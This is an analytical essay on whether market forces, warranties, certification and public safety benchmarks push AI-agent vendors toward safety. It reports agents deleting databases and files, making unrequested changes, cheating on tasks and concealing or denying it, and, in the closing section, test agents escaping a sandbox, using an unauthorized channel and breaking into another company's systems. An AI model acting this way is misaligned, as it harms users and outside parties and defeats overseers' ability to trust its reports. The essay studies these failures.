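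The recall studies suggest that markets often punish defects, but the penalty can be small and hard to detect. Defects are also easier to punish in recalls than in agent failures, because a typical recall announcement names the product, the manufacturer and the defect. When an agent deletes data, there is rarely such an announcement, and the vendor may never accept that its product was defective.

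### Losing trust and staying anyway

Experiments on trust give the market-discipline argument some of its best support. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, and paid them based on accuracy. Participants who had first seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. People apparently forgave a human's errors more readily than an algorithm's.

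Later studies complicate this. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Those participants generally hadn't watched the algorithm fail, so the two results are compatible. People may trust an algorithm at first but lose that trust quickly once they see it fail.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The amount of adjustment allowed made little difference. This could weaken market discipline, because a vendor might keep users after a failure by offering them a new setting or a plan to approve, whether or not this prevents the next failure.

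Participants in these experiments also had an easier choice than developers do, because those who rejected the model lost only a little accuracy on a short task. A developer who rejects agents has to go back to writing all the code by hand, so developers who distrust an agent may check its work more, or switch to a different one, long before they give up agents altogether.

Experienced users of agents seem to respond in this way. Mittal and colleagues collected 365 ratings of failures, 187 of them from people who had experienced the failure they rated. Those people rated it as less serious than did people who only thought it plausible, and their willingness to delegate again was 0.87 points higher on a five-point scale. One participant's agent had changed more than it was asked to. The participant discarded the changes, redid the work by hand, and began to spell out limits in every request,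 but described the failure as only slightly serious.

This is not good evidence that disasters make people more loyal, because the study recruited frequent users of agents, and anyone who had lost a database and quit would probably have been missing from it. Many of the failures participants remembered must also have been mild. But the study describes the customers a vendor still has, and their most common long-term remedy was to change the instructions they gave the agent. These customers do extra work to make up for the product's weakness but pay the same price, so the vendor can't tell from its revenue that anything went wrong.

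Stack Overflow's annual survey of developers found the same mixture of distrust and use on a larger scale. The share who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while the share who used or planned to use them rose from 76% to 84%. The survey asked about the accuracy of AI tools in general, so it can't show how developers would react to a destroyed database.

### What Crane did next

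Crane's reaction was very hostile. He listed earlier complaints about Cursor, said he had contacted lawyers, and told readers, "You may want to reconsider who you use for your infrastructure." His post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

Two days later, after Railway recovered the data, Crane wrote that he had "always LOVED" its service and wanted to work with the company to improve its tools. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery had taken 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Crane told the network that he was "extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day.

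Lemkin, too, had returned to Replit within days. Both men had a chief executive's attention, and their return may show that a good recovery can keep a customer, rather than that customers don't mind failures. A vendor could conclude that it benefits from keeping backups and responding quickly when a famous customer complains.

Crane's continued enthusiasm for AI is also weak evidence of loyalty to any one company. He could use agents every day but stop using Cursor, which would be market discipline. To switch, though, he would have to believe that a rival was safer. Lemkin told Fortune that all AIs "lie", and that this was "as much a feature as a bug". A customer who takes that view has no reason to switch, because he expects the next agent to have the same fault.

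### The cost of leaving

Some customers can't easily change vendors. In Asplund's interview *Product & Engineering leader at Replit on churn & retention*, a former Replit executive said an app became "super sticky" once it relied on Replit for storage or for letting users log in. Replit's typical customer had become a businessperson with no technical training, who wouldn't know how to set up the same app with another hosting company. The executive said Replit was the only way these customers knew to build software.

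In the reputation model, switching costs lower *s*, the share of customers who leave. They also raise *V*, because customers who can't leave keep paying for longer, but the vendor is unlikely to lose that money. The customers with the highest switching costs are also the least able to tell whether a command is dangerous or to restore a database themselves.

Switching vendors is easier for developers whose code sits on their own computers. They can open the same project in Codex one day and Claude Code the next after learning a few commands and rewriting some instructions. The threat of losing customers should therefore discipline vendors of professional coding tools more than vendors that also host the finished product. Replit, which does host it, nevertheless separated its databases. Its wish to win business customers explains this better than fear of losing existing ones.

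Business buyers can pressure vendors in ways that individuals can't. They negotiate contracts, ask for security reviews, and can withhold a purchase worth thousands of subscriptions. Losing one such sale could matter more to a vendor than many angry posts online. Buyers' liability to their own customers and the terms of their insurance may add to the pressure.

But large customers aren't necessarily quick to leave. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns a stake in Anthropic, surveyed technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Only 11% had switched model providers in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to newer models from their existing provider. The survey didn't ask about destructive failures, and the low switching rate probably reflects some customers' satisfaction. Still, it suggests that an incident would have to overcome considerable reluctance to switch.

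The people with the most to lose also don't always choose the product. According to the executive Asplund interviewed, Replit often entered large companies through a few employees who had started using it on their own, and its sales staff closed a deal afterwards. Those employees had picked a tool that made their work faster, and colleagues already depended on it by the time someone responsible for the company's data examined it.

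### Whether autonomy earns more than failures cost

Nobody outside a vendor can measure both sides of this comparison for a real product. The visible figures mostly favor autonomy. Replit's estimated revenue kept multiplying after its agent deleted Lemkin's database and after the company began advertising longer unattended runs. Railway had 3 million users and was adding about 100,000 a week, according to figures from Cooper's interview with the podcast Latent Space. If 1% of its users had left over the PocketOS deletion, new registrations would have replaced them in about two days.

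That calculation makes Railway's position look better than it is, because someone who registers may never become a paying customer, while a company that leaves stops paying. It also leaves out the people who would have registered if they hadn't read Crane's post. Still, the figures show why an executive watching the total might not notice that a failure had cost anything. In a market that has stopped growing, the same departures would show up as a fall in revenue.

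The argument for discipline is stronger over a longer period. Growth will slow eventually, new users will have heard about more failures, and a vendor that wants to sell to banks or hospitals in three years has a reason to protect its reputation now. All of this raises *V* in the model. A vendor with plenty of money can plan for those later customers, but one that may run out of money within a year will put little value on them.

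The size of the failure also matters. Most of the publicized cases ended with the data recovered or the damage limited to one customer. A vendor whose agents erased the records of a thousand companies in one afternoon would face a much higher *s*, and the customers' growth forecasts would not reassure it. The experience of Replit and Railway doesn't rule out that such an event would change vendors' behavior, because neither company went through one.

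### Do customers prefer confidence?

Customers who punish errors might also punish an agent that admits doubt. The debate about this began with chatbots. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argued that models make things up partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

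"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 60% sure should then abstain, because answering would lose it 0.6 points on average, while one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6 by answering. The same rule can tell an agent when to ask the user before acting, with the loss from a bad action in place of the penalty.

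In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), the computer scientist Wei Xing argued that if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to 30% of questions, users accustomed to confident answers would soon abandon it. Xing accepted that businesses in fields where errors are expensive have reason to pay for a system that estimates its own uncertainty.

Neither side tested how many customers would leave. Kalai and colleagues analyzed scoring rules, and Xing based the forecast on a judgment about consumers. That forecast is plausible for someone who asks a chatbot for an actor's birthday, because "I don't know" is no use to them and a wrong date does them little harm.

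An agent's question is different because the agent continues the work once the user answers, so the user still gets the finished task. Such questions can also be infrequent. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, far below 30% of conversations. An agent that asked only about irreversible actions would avoid most of what Xing expected users to dislike.

The users in the study by Mittal and colleagues didn't seem to mind a needless question much, rating its seriousness at 1.93 out of 5 on average. Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 and made people less willing to delegate again than other failures did. On these ratings, a vendor should much prefer an agent that risks asking a needless question to one that risks bypassing a security control.

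However, participants were rating a short description of one incident. One needless question is trivial, but people turn prompts off when they get fifty in an afternoon. What users say they want also differs from what they choose. Most developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted a check before changes to critical code, yet many users turn such checks off. The reason may be that people want a few good questions and current products ask too many poor ones. If so, there is unmet demand for agents that ask only when a question is worthwhile, and the first vendor to meet it could profit.

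### Why punishment may buy containment

If customers punish a vendor severely enough to change its behavior, the vendor will look for the cheapest way to keep their data safe, since most customers don't care how it does so. The cheapest way may not be to have the agent ask users better questions.

For the invented vendor in the growing market, a careless agent brings in $6.5 million more than one that asks, but it also risks an expected $4 million in lost customers, for a net gain of $2.5 million. If the vendor instead spends $3 million on containment that removes the same risk without slowing the agent, it keeps the $6.5 million and nets $3.5 million, which makes containment the most profitable of the three options.

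If customers became twice as unforgiving, the expected loss would rise to $8 million, and a careless agent would leave the vendor $1.5 million worse off than an agent that asks. Market discipline would therefore rule out the careless agent. But a contained agent would still be worth $3.5 million more than one that asks, so harsher punishment would not make asking the more attractive option.

The order changes if containment is expensive or gets in the way of the work. An agent that repairs a live database needs access to it, so the vendor can't put the data out of reach without making the agent useless. A copy to practice on or a delay before deletion may help, but some changes have to take effect at once. In such cases, having the agent ask the user a question at the right moment could be the cheapest protection, provided the user is there to answer.

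Crane mostly demanded technical limits. He wanted access tokens that work only for particular operations and environments, backups stored away from the original data, and published commitments on recovery. He also argued that instructions to a model can't be the only safeguard, and that the systems an agent connects to have to enforce the rules. Railway gave him a 48-hour delay on deletions. Cooper said the further improvements he and Crane were discussing were already in development before the incident, so Crane's anger may have influenced them less than their timing suggests.

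Crane did demand that a person confirm any destructive operation before it ran, in a way that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. But the hosting company, Railway, would ask for that confirmation, whichever agent the customer used. Cursor could go on selling an agent that works without interruption and leave it to Railway to stop the user before a deletion.

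## Whether competition wears away safety that buyers cannot see

Customers can punish a vendor only for failures they know about. Much of what makes an agent safe is invisible to them, and according to the race-to-the-bottom argument, vendors will cut back on that part.

### What a buyer can find out

*Information and Consumer Behavior* (Nelson, 1970) separated qualities that buyers can check before a purchase from qualities they learn about by using the product. A shopper can inspect clothes in the store but has to open a bottle of wine to judge it, two examples taken from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after using the product.

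Car repair is a standard example. If a mechanic replaces good brake shoes, the car brakes just as it would if the old ones had been faulty, so the driver never learns that the job was unnecessary. Bad outcomes can mislead a buyer too. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) points out that a wisdom tooth may start hurting even if it was in perfect condition at the last checkup, so the toothache doesn't prove that the dentist was careless.

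Buyers can compare the prices of agents before signing up, and they learn within days whether an agent's code runs. If an agent deletes a database, the owner usually finds out at once. Unrequested edits are harder to spot. A developer who reads every changed line will find them, but one who only runs the program may find them months later or never.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which give some idea of what users notice. A language model sorted the complaints, and nobody verified them. About 43% describe an agent doing more than the user wanted, and 17% describe destructive actions. Only 1.2% describe tampering with tests, and 0.4% describe a hidden backdoor. Tampering and backdoors may be rare, or users may seldom detect them, and the complaints can't show which.

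A small chance of disaster is hard for buyers to judge. If a careless agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of destroying a customer's database, about 97.6% of its customers will go two years without such a loss.

### From a hidden quality to a race

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how good products can be driven out of a market when buyers can't judge quality. In his main example, used cars, sellers know whether their car is a bad one, a "lemon", but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale then gets worse, and the price falls further.

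The same can happen with agents. In a hypothetical market, buyers would pay $100 a month for an agent they knew to be careful and $60 for one they knew to be careless. The $40 difference is the expected loss from the careless agent, a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of losing data worth $40,000. A careful agent costs $85 a month to provide, and a careless one $50. If half of the agents are careful and buyers can't tell which, they will pay the average value, $80. Vendors of careful agents then lose $5 a month on each customer and leave the market. Buyers realize that only careless agents remain, and the price drops to $60.

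With these numbers, the careful vendor could stay if more than 62.5% of the agents on sale were careful, because the average price would then exceed $85. A used car's quality is fixed before its owner decides to sell it, but a vendor can choose how much care to take. If every vendor were careful and charged $100, each would earn $15 per customer. The first to drop its safeguards would earn $50, since buyers wouldn't notice, so every vendor would have a reason to drop them. Once they had all done so and buyers had caught on, each would earn $10, less than if they had all stayed careful.

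This conclusion follows only if buyers cannot see how careful a vendor is, care costs the vendor something, and a vendor that cuts back on care gains money or customers. Careful vendors must also be unable to prove their care or agree on a common standard.

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson explained why software vendors might gain from taking less care over security. A software platform becomes more valuable as more people use it and more companies write programs for it, so the first vendor to release one may keep the market for years. Security measures delay the release and make work harder for the outside programmers the vendor wants to attract. Anderson concluded that it was rational to release an insecure product early and repair it a few versions later. In this account, buyers may choose a product they know is insecure because everyone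 else has chosen it.

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. If the leading team has a capability of 0.9 and its rival 0.6, the leader can choose a safety level just under 0.3 and still beat a rival that takes no precautions. If the rival improves to 0.8, the leader has to lower its safety to just under 0.1 to win, and the chance of disaster rises from about 70% to about 90%.

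Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their model, adding more teams can increase the danger, as can telling teams how capable they and their rivals are. The second finding suggests a drawback to public capability rankings, because a vendor that sees its lead is narrow knows it can't be very careful without losing that lead. But the model assumes a single winner and a disaster that ruins everyone. Agent vendors share a market, and most of the damage from a deleted database falls on one customer, so the model describes the pressure on vendors better than the outcome.

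*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats such races as a collective action problem. In their analysis, companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, share the benefits of cooperating, lose little if a rival stops cooperating, and gain little from stopping themselves. It also helps if all of them suffer when nobody cooperates. Companies can therefore sometimes avoid a race to the bottom, for example by letting outsiders check what each of them is doing.

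### What vendors disclose about their agents

The best evidence on whether buyers can see an agent's safety is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026). They collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025 and wrote to the companies behind them. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Vendors disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. The index has eight entries per agent on safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of these 240 entries were blank.

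A blank entry means that the researchers found nothing public, so the vendor may have run tests and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to make corrections, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about what agents could do and little about their safety. The two editions chose their agents by different criteria, so comparing them doesn't show whether disclosure is improving.

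Buyers cannot tell from a vendor's silence about safety alone whether it is careful or careless. But Grossman and Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that if sellers can prove their quality cheaply, the best one will do so to stand out, then the next best, until buyers assume that anyone still silent has something to hide. In the agent market, a few vendors have disclosed a lot, but the rest have not followed. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported the most, while Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in only one category. If buyers treated silence as a warning, the other vendors would have had a strong reason to publish.

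This pattern also counts against a simple version of Akerlof's argument. The vendors that disclose most about safety are still in the market, and they include some of the largest. This shows that a vendor can pay for testing and survive. It doesn't prove that buyers reward disclosure, because these vendors may be able to afford testing because they are large.

Agents for businesses had the largest share of blank entries, 66%, compared with 44% for chat products, even though business buyers might seem likely to demand better information. Vendors of business agents more often publish certificates of compliance with standards such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects customers' data. The researchers found at least one compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents. HubSpot, for example, documents several certifications and an outside firm's security test of its agents, but not the test's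 methods or results. Businesses seem to get evidence on the questions that their purchasing departments have long asked, which do not yet include whether an agent will delete the wrong records.

### Violations that task scores miss

Buyers who can't find safety results may fall back on scores for completed tasks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such scores leave out, using about 7,400 tasks based on 115 real code repositories. The benchmark checks whether the agent did what the user wanted and records ten other faults, such as changing code that the task didn't mention, deleting files without being asked, or altering the computer's settings.

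One group of tasks involved running or testing an existing function. Claude Code, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed 0.5% of them, but it left behind files that nobody had requested in 79% of runs and changed the computing environment unnecessarily in 28%, for example by installing packages. The open-source agent smolagents, using GPT-5, failed 11.5% of the same tasks, left extra files in 41% of runs and made unnecessary changes to the environment in 2.5%. A buyer who compared only the failure rates would have chosen Claude Code without learning that it more often did things the task didn't require.

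Claude Code had the lowest average rate of faults of the agents tested on writing code, so it wasn't more careless in general. In tasks that involved moving or deleting files, it failed 2% of the time but removed a file it shouldn't have in 12% of runs.

Many of the extra files were test scripts and drafts, which are annoying but not dangerous. Do and colleagues counted extra files by comparing the project before and after the agent's work, but they used a language model to judge whether the agent had completed the task. That model agreed with human reviewers on only 72% of a sample, so the true failure rate could be well above 0.5%. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

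Do and colleagues then tried to reduce the faults. Written rules did little, moving the average fault rate from 12.8% to 13.0% for smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% for another agent, OpenHands. A small set of rules and specialized tools chosen for each task, such as a tool that could edit only one function, cut the rates to 6.1% and 12.3%. The agents also failed fewer tasks with those tools.

That result weakens the premise that a vendor must give up performance to be more careful. Customers notice when an agent fails less often, and in this case they would also have received the improvement they couldn't see. Claude Code's sandbox similarly removed most approval prompts while limiting what a mistake could affect. The premise holds better for safeguards that users notice as delays, so competition is more likely to wear away a second person's review of each deployment than a sandbox, even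 if both prevent the same number of disasters.

### Certification and warranties

Akerlof described institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and licenses. In a market for AI agents, an outside expert could certify that a product is careful, or the vendor could promise to pay if it isn't.

Certification works only if the certifier is willing to fail its customers. Anderson pointed out that a vendor that pays for its own security evaluation can choose the most lenient evaluator. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2006) found that websites with a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe had little reason to reject a paying applicant, and a dubious site had more to gain from a seal than a famous one did.

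AI evaluators are trying to avoid this. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has written AEF-1, a standard for independent testing that requires evaluators to publish a policy on conflicts of interest. Under this standard, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that it received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing directly from AI developers. It also says it has done no paid evaluations.

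Disclosure lets a reader discount a finding but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes, and that its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He also objects that the standard can't deal with evaluators' dependence on developers for access. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model thoroughly before release, and may worry that a harsh report will make permission harder to get next time. A government body has less reason to worry about income, and at least one has published unwelcome results. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, that the new model took unauthorized actions more often than two of OpenAI's earlier models.

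With a warranty, the buyer doesn't have to trust an evaluator. Suppose the careful vendor in the invented market charges $98 a month and promises to pay $40,000 if its agent destroys a customer's database. The promise costs it almost nothing, so it earns about $13 a month per customer. A careless vendor that made the same promise would pay out $40 a month per customer on average and earn $8, less than the $10 it can earn by selling its agent as careless for $60. Only the careful vendor gains from making the promise, so buyers can tell from it which agent is careful.

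Experimental evidence supports holding sellers liable. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had 936 participants trade credence goods in a laboratory under different rules. Liability, which obliged sellers to provide a good that solved the buyer's problem, made the market work much better. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient.

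Hua and colleagues designed a system to provide such a warranty for agents. The vendor registers a rule, such as "no destructive actions without permission", and deposits money that it can't quietly withdraw. The program around the agent records each action. A customer who believes the agent broke the rule files a claim and puts down a deposit of their own, and an independent verifier checks the record. If the claim holds up, the customer is automatically entitled to a fixed payment. In tests on three benchmarks, the system recognized a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. That rose to 79.8% when the program recorded users' permissions in a more structured form. The system's false alarm rate was about 7%.

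This warranty would work better for deleted databases than for unrequested edits, because customers have to notice a violation before they can claim. It would also cover only rules that a program can check. A vendor could promise that its agent will email nobody outside a list, but not that it will always understand what "clean up" means.

Vendors might also hesitate to offer warranties because of the financial risk. Customers with a warranty might grant an agent more access than they should, and the vendor would pay for the damage their carelessness caused. A faulty update could also harm many customers at once. If it destroyed the data of 1,000 customers covered for $40,000 each, the vendor would owe $40 million in one month. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms generally cap the companies' liability at a year's fees, which leaves most of that risk with customers.

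### Measuring safety in public

Public tests could help buyers without requiring vendors to pay for certificates or accept liability. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Cheating here includes crossing a boundary to finish a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The user who assigned the task would have seen only that there was more space.

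| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The table shows nine of the 20 models. The differences between the top and bottom models are too large to be due to chance, but those between neighboring models may be due to chance. Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

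The spread in cheating rates is evidence against both extreme positions. Not all the models cheated often, as they would have if competition had worn away every quality that buyers can't see. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, and a public ranking can't explain the improvement, because Anthropic built both models before the tracker existed. Developers have their own reasons to reduce cheating, since an agent that fakes its results is useless for their research and irritates customers who catch it. But a buyer choosing between two leading companies' products could have ended up with a model that cheated in more than half of its runs.

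This is difficult to measure. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that evaluators usually find cheating through human inspection or a language model acting as judge, and that both can be unreliable. He instead plants opportunities to cheat, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Evaluators also can't rely on asking the agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it.

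Rare disasters are even harder to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent destroys data less than once in 1,000 tasks, an evaluator needs about 3,000 tasks with no data loss. Twenty-five scenarios are enough to distinguish Gemini 3.8 Flash from GPT-6.2 Astra, but too few to show that either is safe enough to work unsupervised on a company's records. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's higher rate of destructive actions in its own simulations, but the difference was less than 0.02 percentage points, which an outside tester would struggle to detect.

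A good score on one hidden quality doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Google's newest models did worse on cheating than OpenAI's and Anthropic's but were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads. The tracker also tests models rather than complete products. A model that occasionally cheats inside a restrictive sandbox could do less damage than a better-behaved one with a password to the live database.

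Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. None of this suggests that the results are wrong. Gray Swan publishes its data, but it keeps the benchmark items private so that developers can't train on them, which means outsiders can't fully check the method.

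### Whether buyers use the figures

Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as capability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a translation of a TechCrunch report. That would require buyers to act on the figures, or vendors to expect them to. The tracker is days old, so there is no evidence yet of either.

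Restaurant hygiene is a partial comparison. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene and fewer people went to the hospital with food poisoning. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the health data and found no such fall in illness after accounting for an earlier salmonella outbreak. Public grades can therefore change what buyers choose and what inspectors record without making the product safer.

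Every customer also sees a grade in a window when deciding whether to buy. Few developers will look up a benchmark before they open their code editor, and many use whichever agent their employer provides. Professional buyers are more likely to read the figures, and most vendors of agents are themselves buyers, because they get their models from other companies. Nearly all the agents in the 2025 Index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company such as Cursor has the expertise to compare the models' cheating rates, and it would share the blame if it chose badly.

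### Microsoft and the worms of 2001

Microsoft's response to a series of computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) is a useful historical test, because buyers couldn't judge software security either. Two versions of Windows could look equally good in a store even if one had far more flaws that an attacker could exploit.

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, according to *Code-Red: a case study on the spread and victims of an Internet worm* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002). It used a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default, so some owners didn't know they were running it. In September another worm, Nimda, spread through IIS, email and shared folders. The research firm Gartner then advised businesses hit by both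 worms to look for alternatives to IIS. One alternative, Apache, was free and already popular.

The worms made the weak security of Windows visible to customers. Customers still couldn't count the flaws, but they could see that attackers had exploited two sets of them on a huge scale within three months, and that everyone knew the software was Microsoft's.

In a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" on 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees that security should come before new features when the two conflicted. The company then stopped most development of Windows for about two months while some 8,500 employees took training and searched its code for flaws. Most editions of Windows Server 2003 no longer installed the IIS web server by default. In 2004 Microsoft made a set of security checks mandatory for most of its products.

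The evidence that this worked is good but incomplete. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2004), by Microsoft's Steve Lipner, reported fewer than half as many serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 as for Windows 2000 over the same period after release. But Microsoft wrote and counted those bulletins itself, and one bulletin can cover several flaws. The review also missed at least one serious flaw in Windows Server 2003, which the Blaster worm used to spread in August 2003. In 2008 the Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers.

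Defaults changed slowly as well. Windows XP had a built-in firewall when it went on sale in October 2001, but Microsoft left it off by default until an update in August 2004, a year after Blaster and three years after Code Red.

The case is encouraging in one respect. Microsoft repaired the flaws that the worms had used, but it also searched for flaws that nobody had exploited yet and that customers could not have seen, and it kept searching after press coverage had declined. A visible failure can evidently make a vendor invest in quality that customers cannot see, if the failure convinces them that the whole product is unsound.

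But Microsoft could delay a release for two months without losing its market, because Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers and the company was highly profitable. An agent vendor whose rivals release new models every few weeks would lose far more from such a pause. The worms also affected hundreds of thousands of computers at once, while agents have so far mostly destroyed data one customer at a time, and observers often blame the customer for the loss.

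### Visible failures first

If buyers can punish vendors only for the failures they see, vendors are likely to fix visible failures before hidden ones, even when the hidden ones do more harm in total. The changes at Replit, Railway and OpenAI fit this prediction because each followed a data loss that many people had heard about. OpenAI's case supports it most strongly, because OpenAI had already found the danger in its own tests.

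The results from Do and colleagues also support this. The agents rarely changed a function's signature, the part that other code depends on, and the rate stayed below 5% for every agent and group of tasks. Changing a signature tends to break the program, so users notice it quickly, and the automated tests that developers use in training detect it quickly too. Leftover files and unnecessary changes to the environment were common, and these don't break anything at first. Training an agent to pass tests that don't check for hidden faults would produce this pattern, even if developers never decided to neglect those faults.

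The prediction is about what vendors do first, and some do more. Anthropic built a classifier to catch overreaching actions, including ones that users might not have noticed, and the leading developers' newest models rarely cheat. These companies employ researchers who look for hidden faults, and they use their own agents heavily enough to be harmed by those faults themselves. The pressure to neglect safety that buyers cannot see should be strongest on vendors with neither advantage, such as a small company that builds an agent on someone else's model.

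The tracker will allow a sharper test. Now that cheating rates are public, they should fall fastest on the kinds of cheating Gray Swan measures, and among vendors whose customers read the results. If agents also become less likely to leave unrequested changes or delete files they shouldn't on unpublished tests, then vendors are also improving safety that buyers can't see. If only the published rates improve, then publishing them has made more of safety visible to buyers but hasn't changed how vendors treat the part that is still hidden.

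## When the failure harms people who are not customers

A customer who loses a database because of an agent can switch vendors, but people who never bought the agent have no subscription to cancel. If a company's agent overloads someone else's website while gathering prices, the website's owner bears the loss and the company still gets its prices. Economists call a loss that falls on people outside a transaction an external cost. The usual example is pollution, such as waste from a paper mill that harms people downstream, who are rarely the mill's customers.

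Market discipline is weak in such cases. The invented vendor in the reputation model stayed careful because carelessness would have gained it $1.5 million but cost it an expected $2 million in lost customers. If a failure hurts only outsiders, perhaps 1% of customers leave instead of 10%, and the expected loss falls to $200,000. The rest of the pressure has to come from elsewhere. Let *F* be what a failure costs the vendor through lawsuits, government action, bad publicity and resignations. With the other symbols as before, care then pays when

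*G* < *q* × (*s* × *V* + *F*)

For the invented vendor, *F* has to exceed $6.5 million if people are as likely as before to trace the failure to the vendor. But an outsider may not know that an agent caused the damage, let alone whose agent it was. If *q*, the chance of being caught, falls from 20% to 2%, *F* has to exceed $74 million.

The buyer can end up paying some of the cost. A business whose agent damages a supplier's computers may have to compensate the supplier, and would then want a safer agent. But the best-documented cases of 2026 had no buyer, because the agents were working for the companies that built them.

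### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, exchanged messages through an unauthorized channel, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

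Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible to solve. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but reasoned that the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

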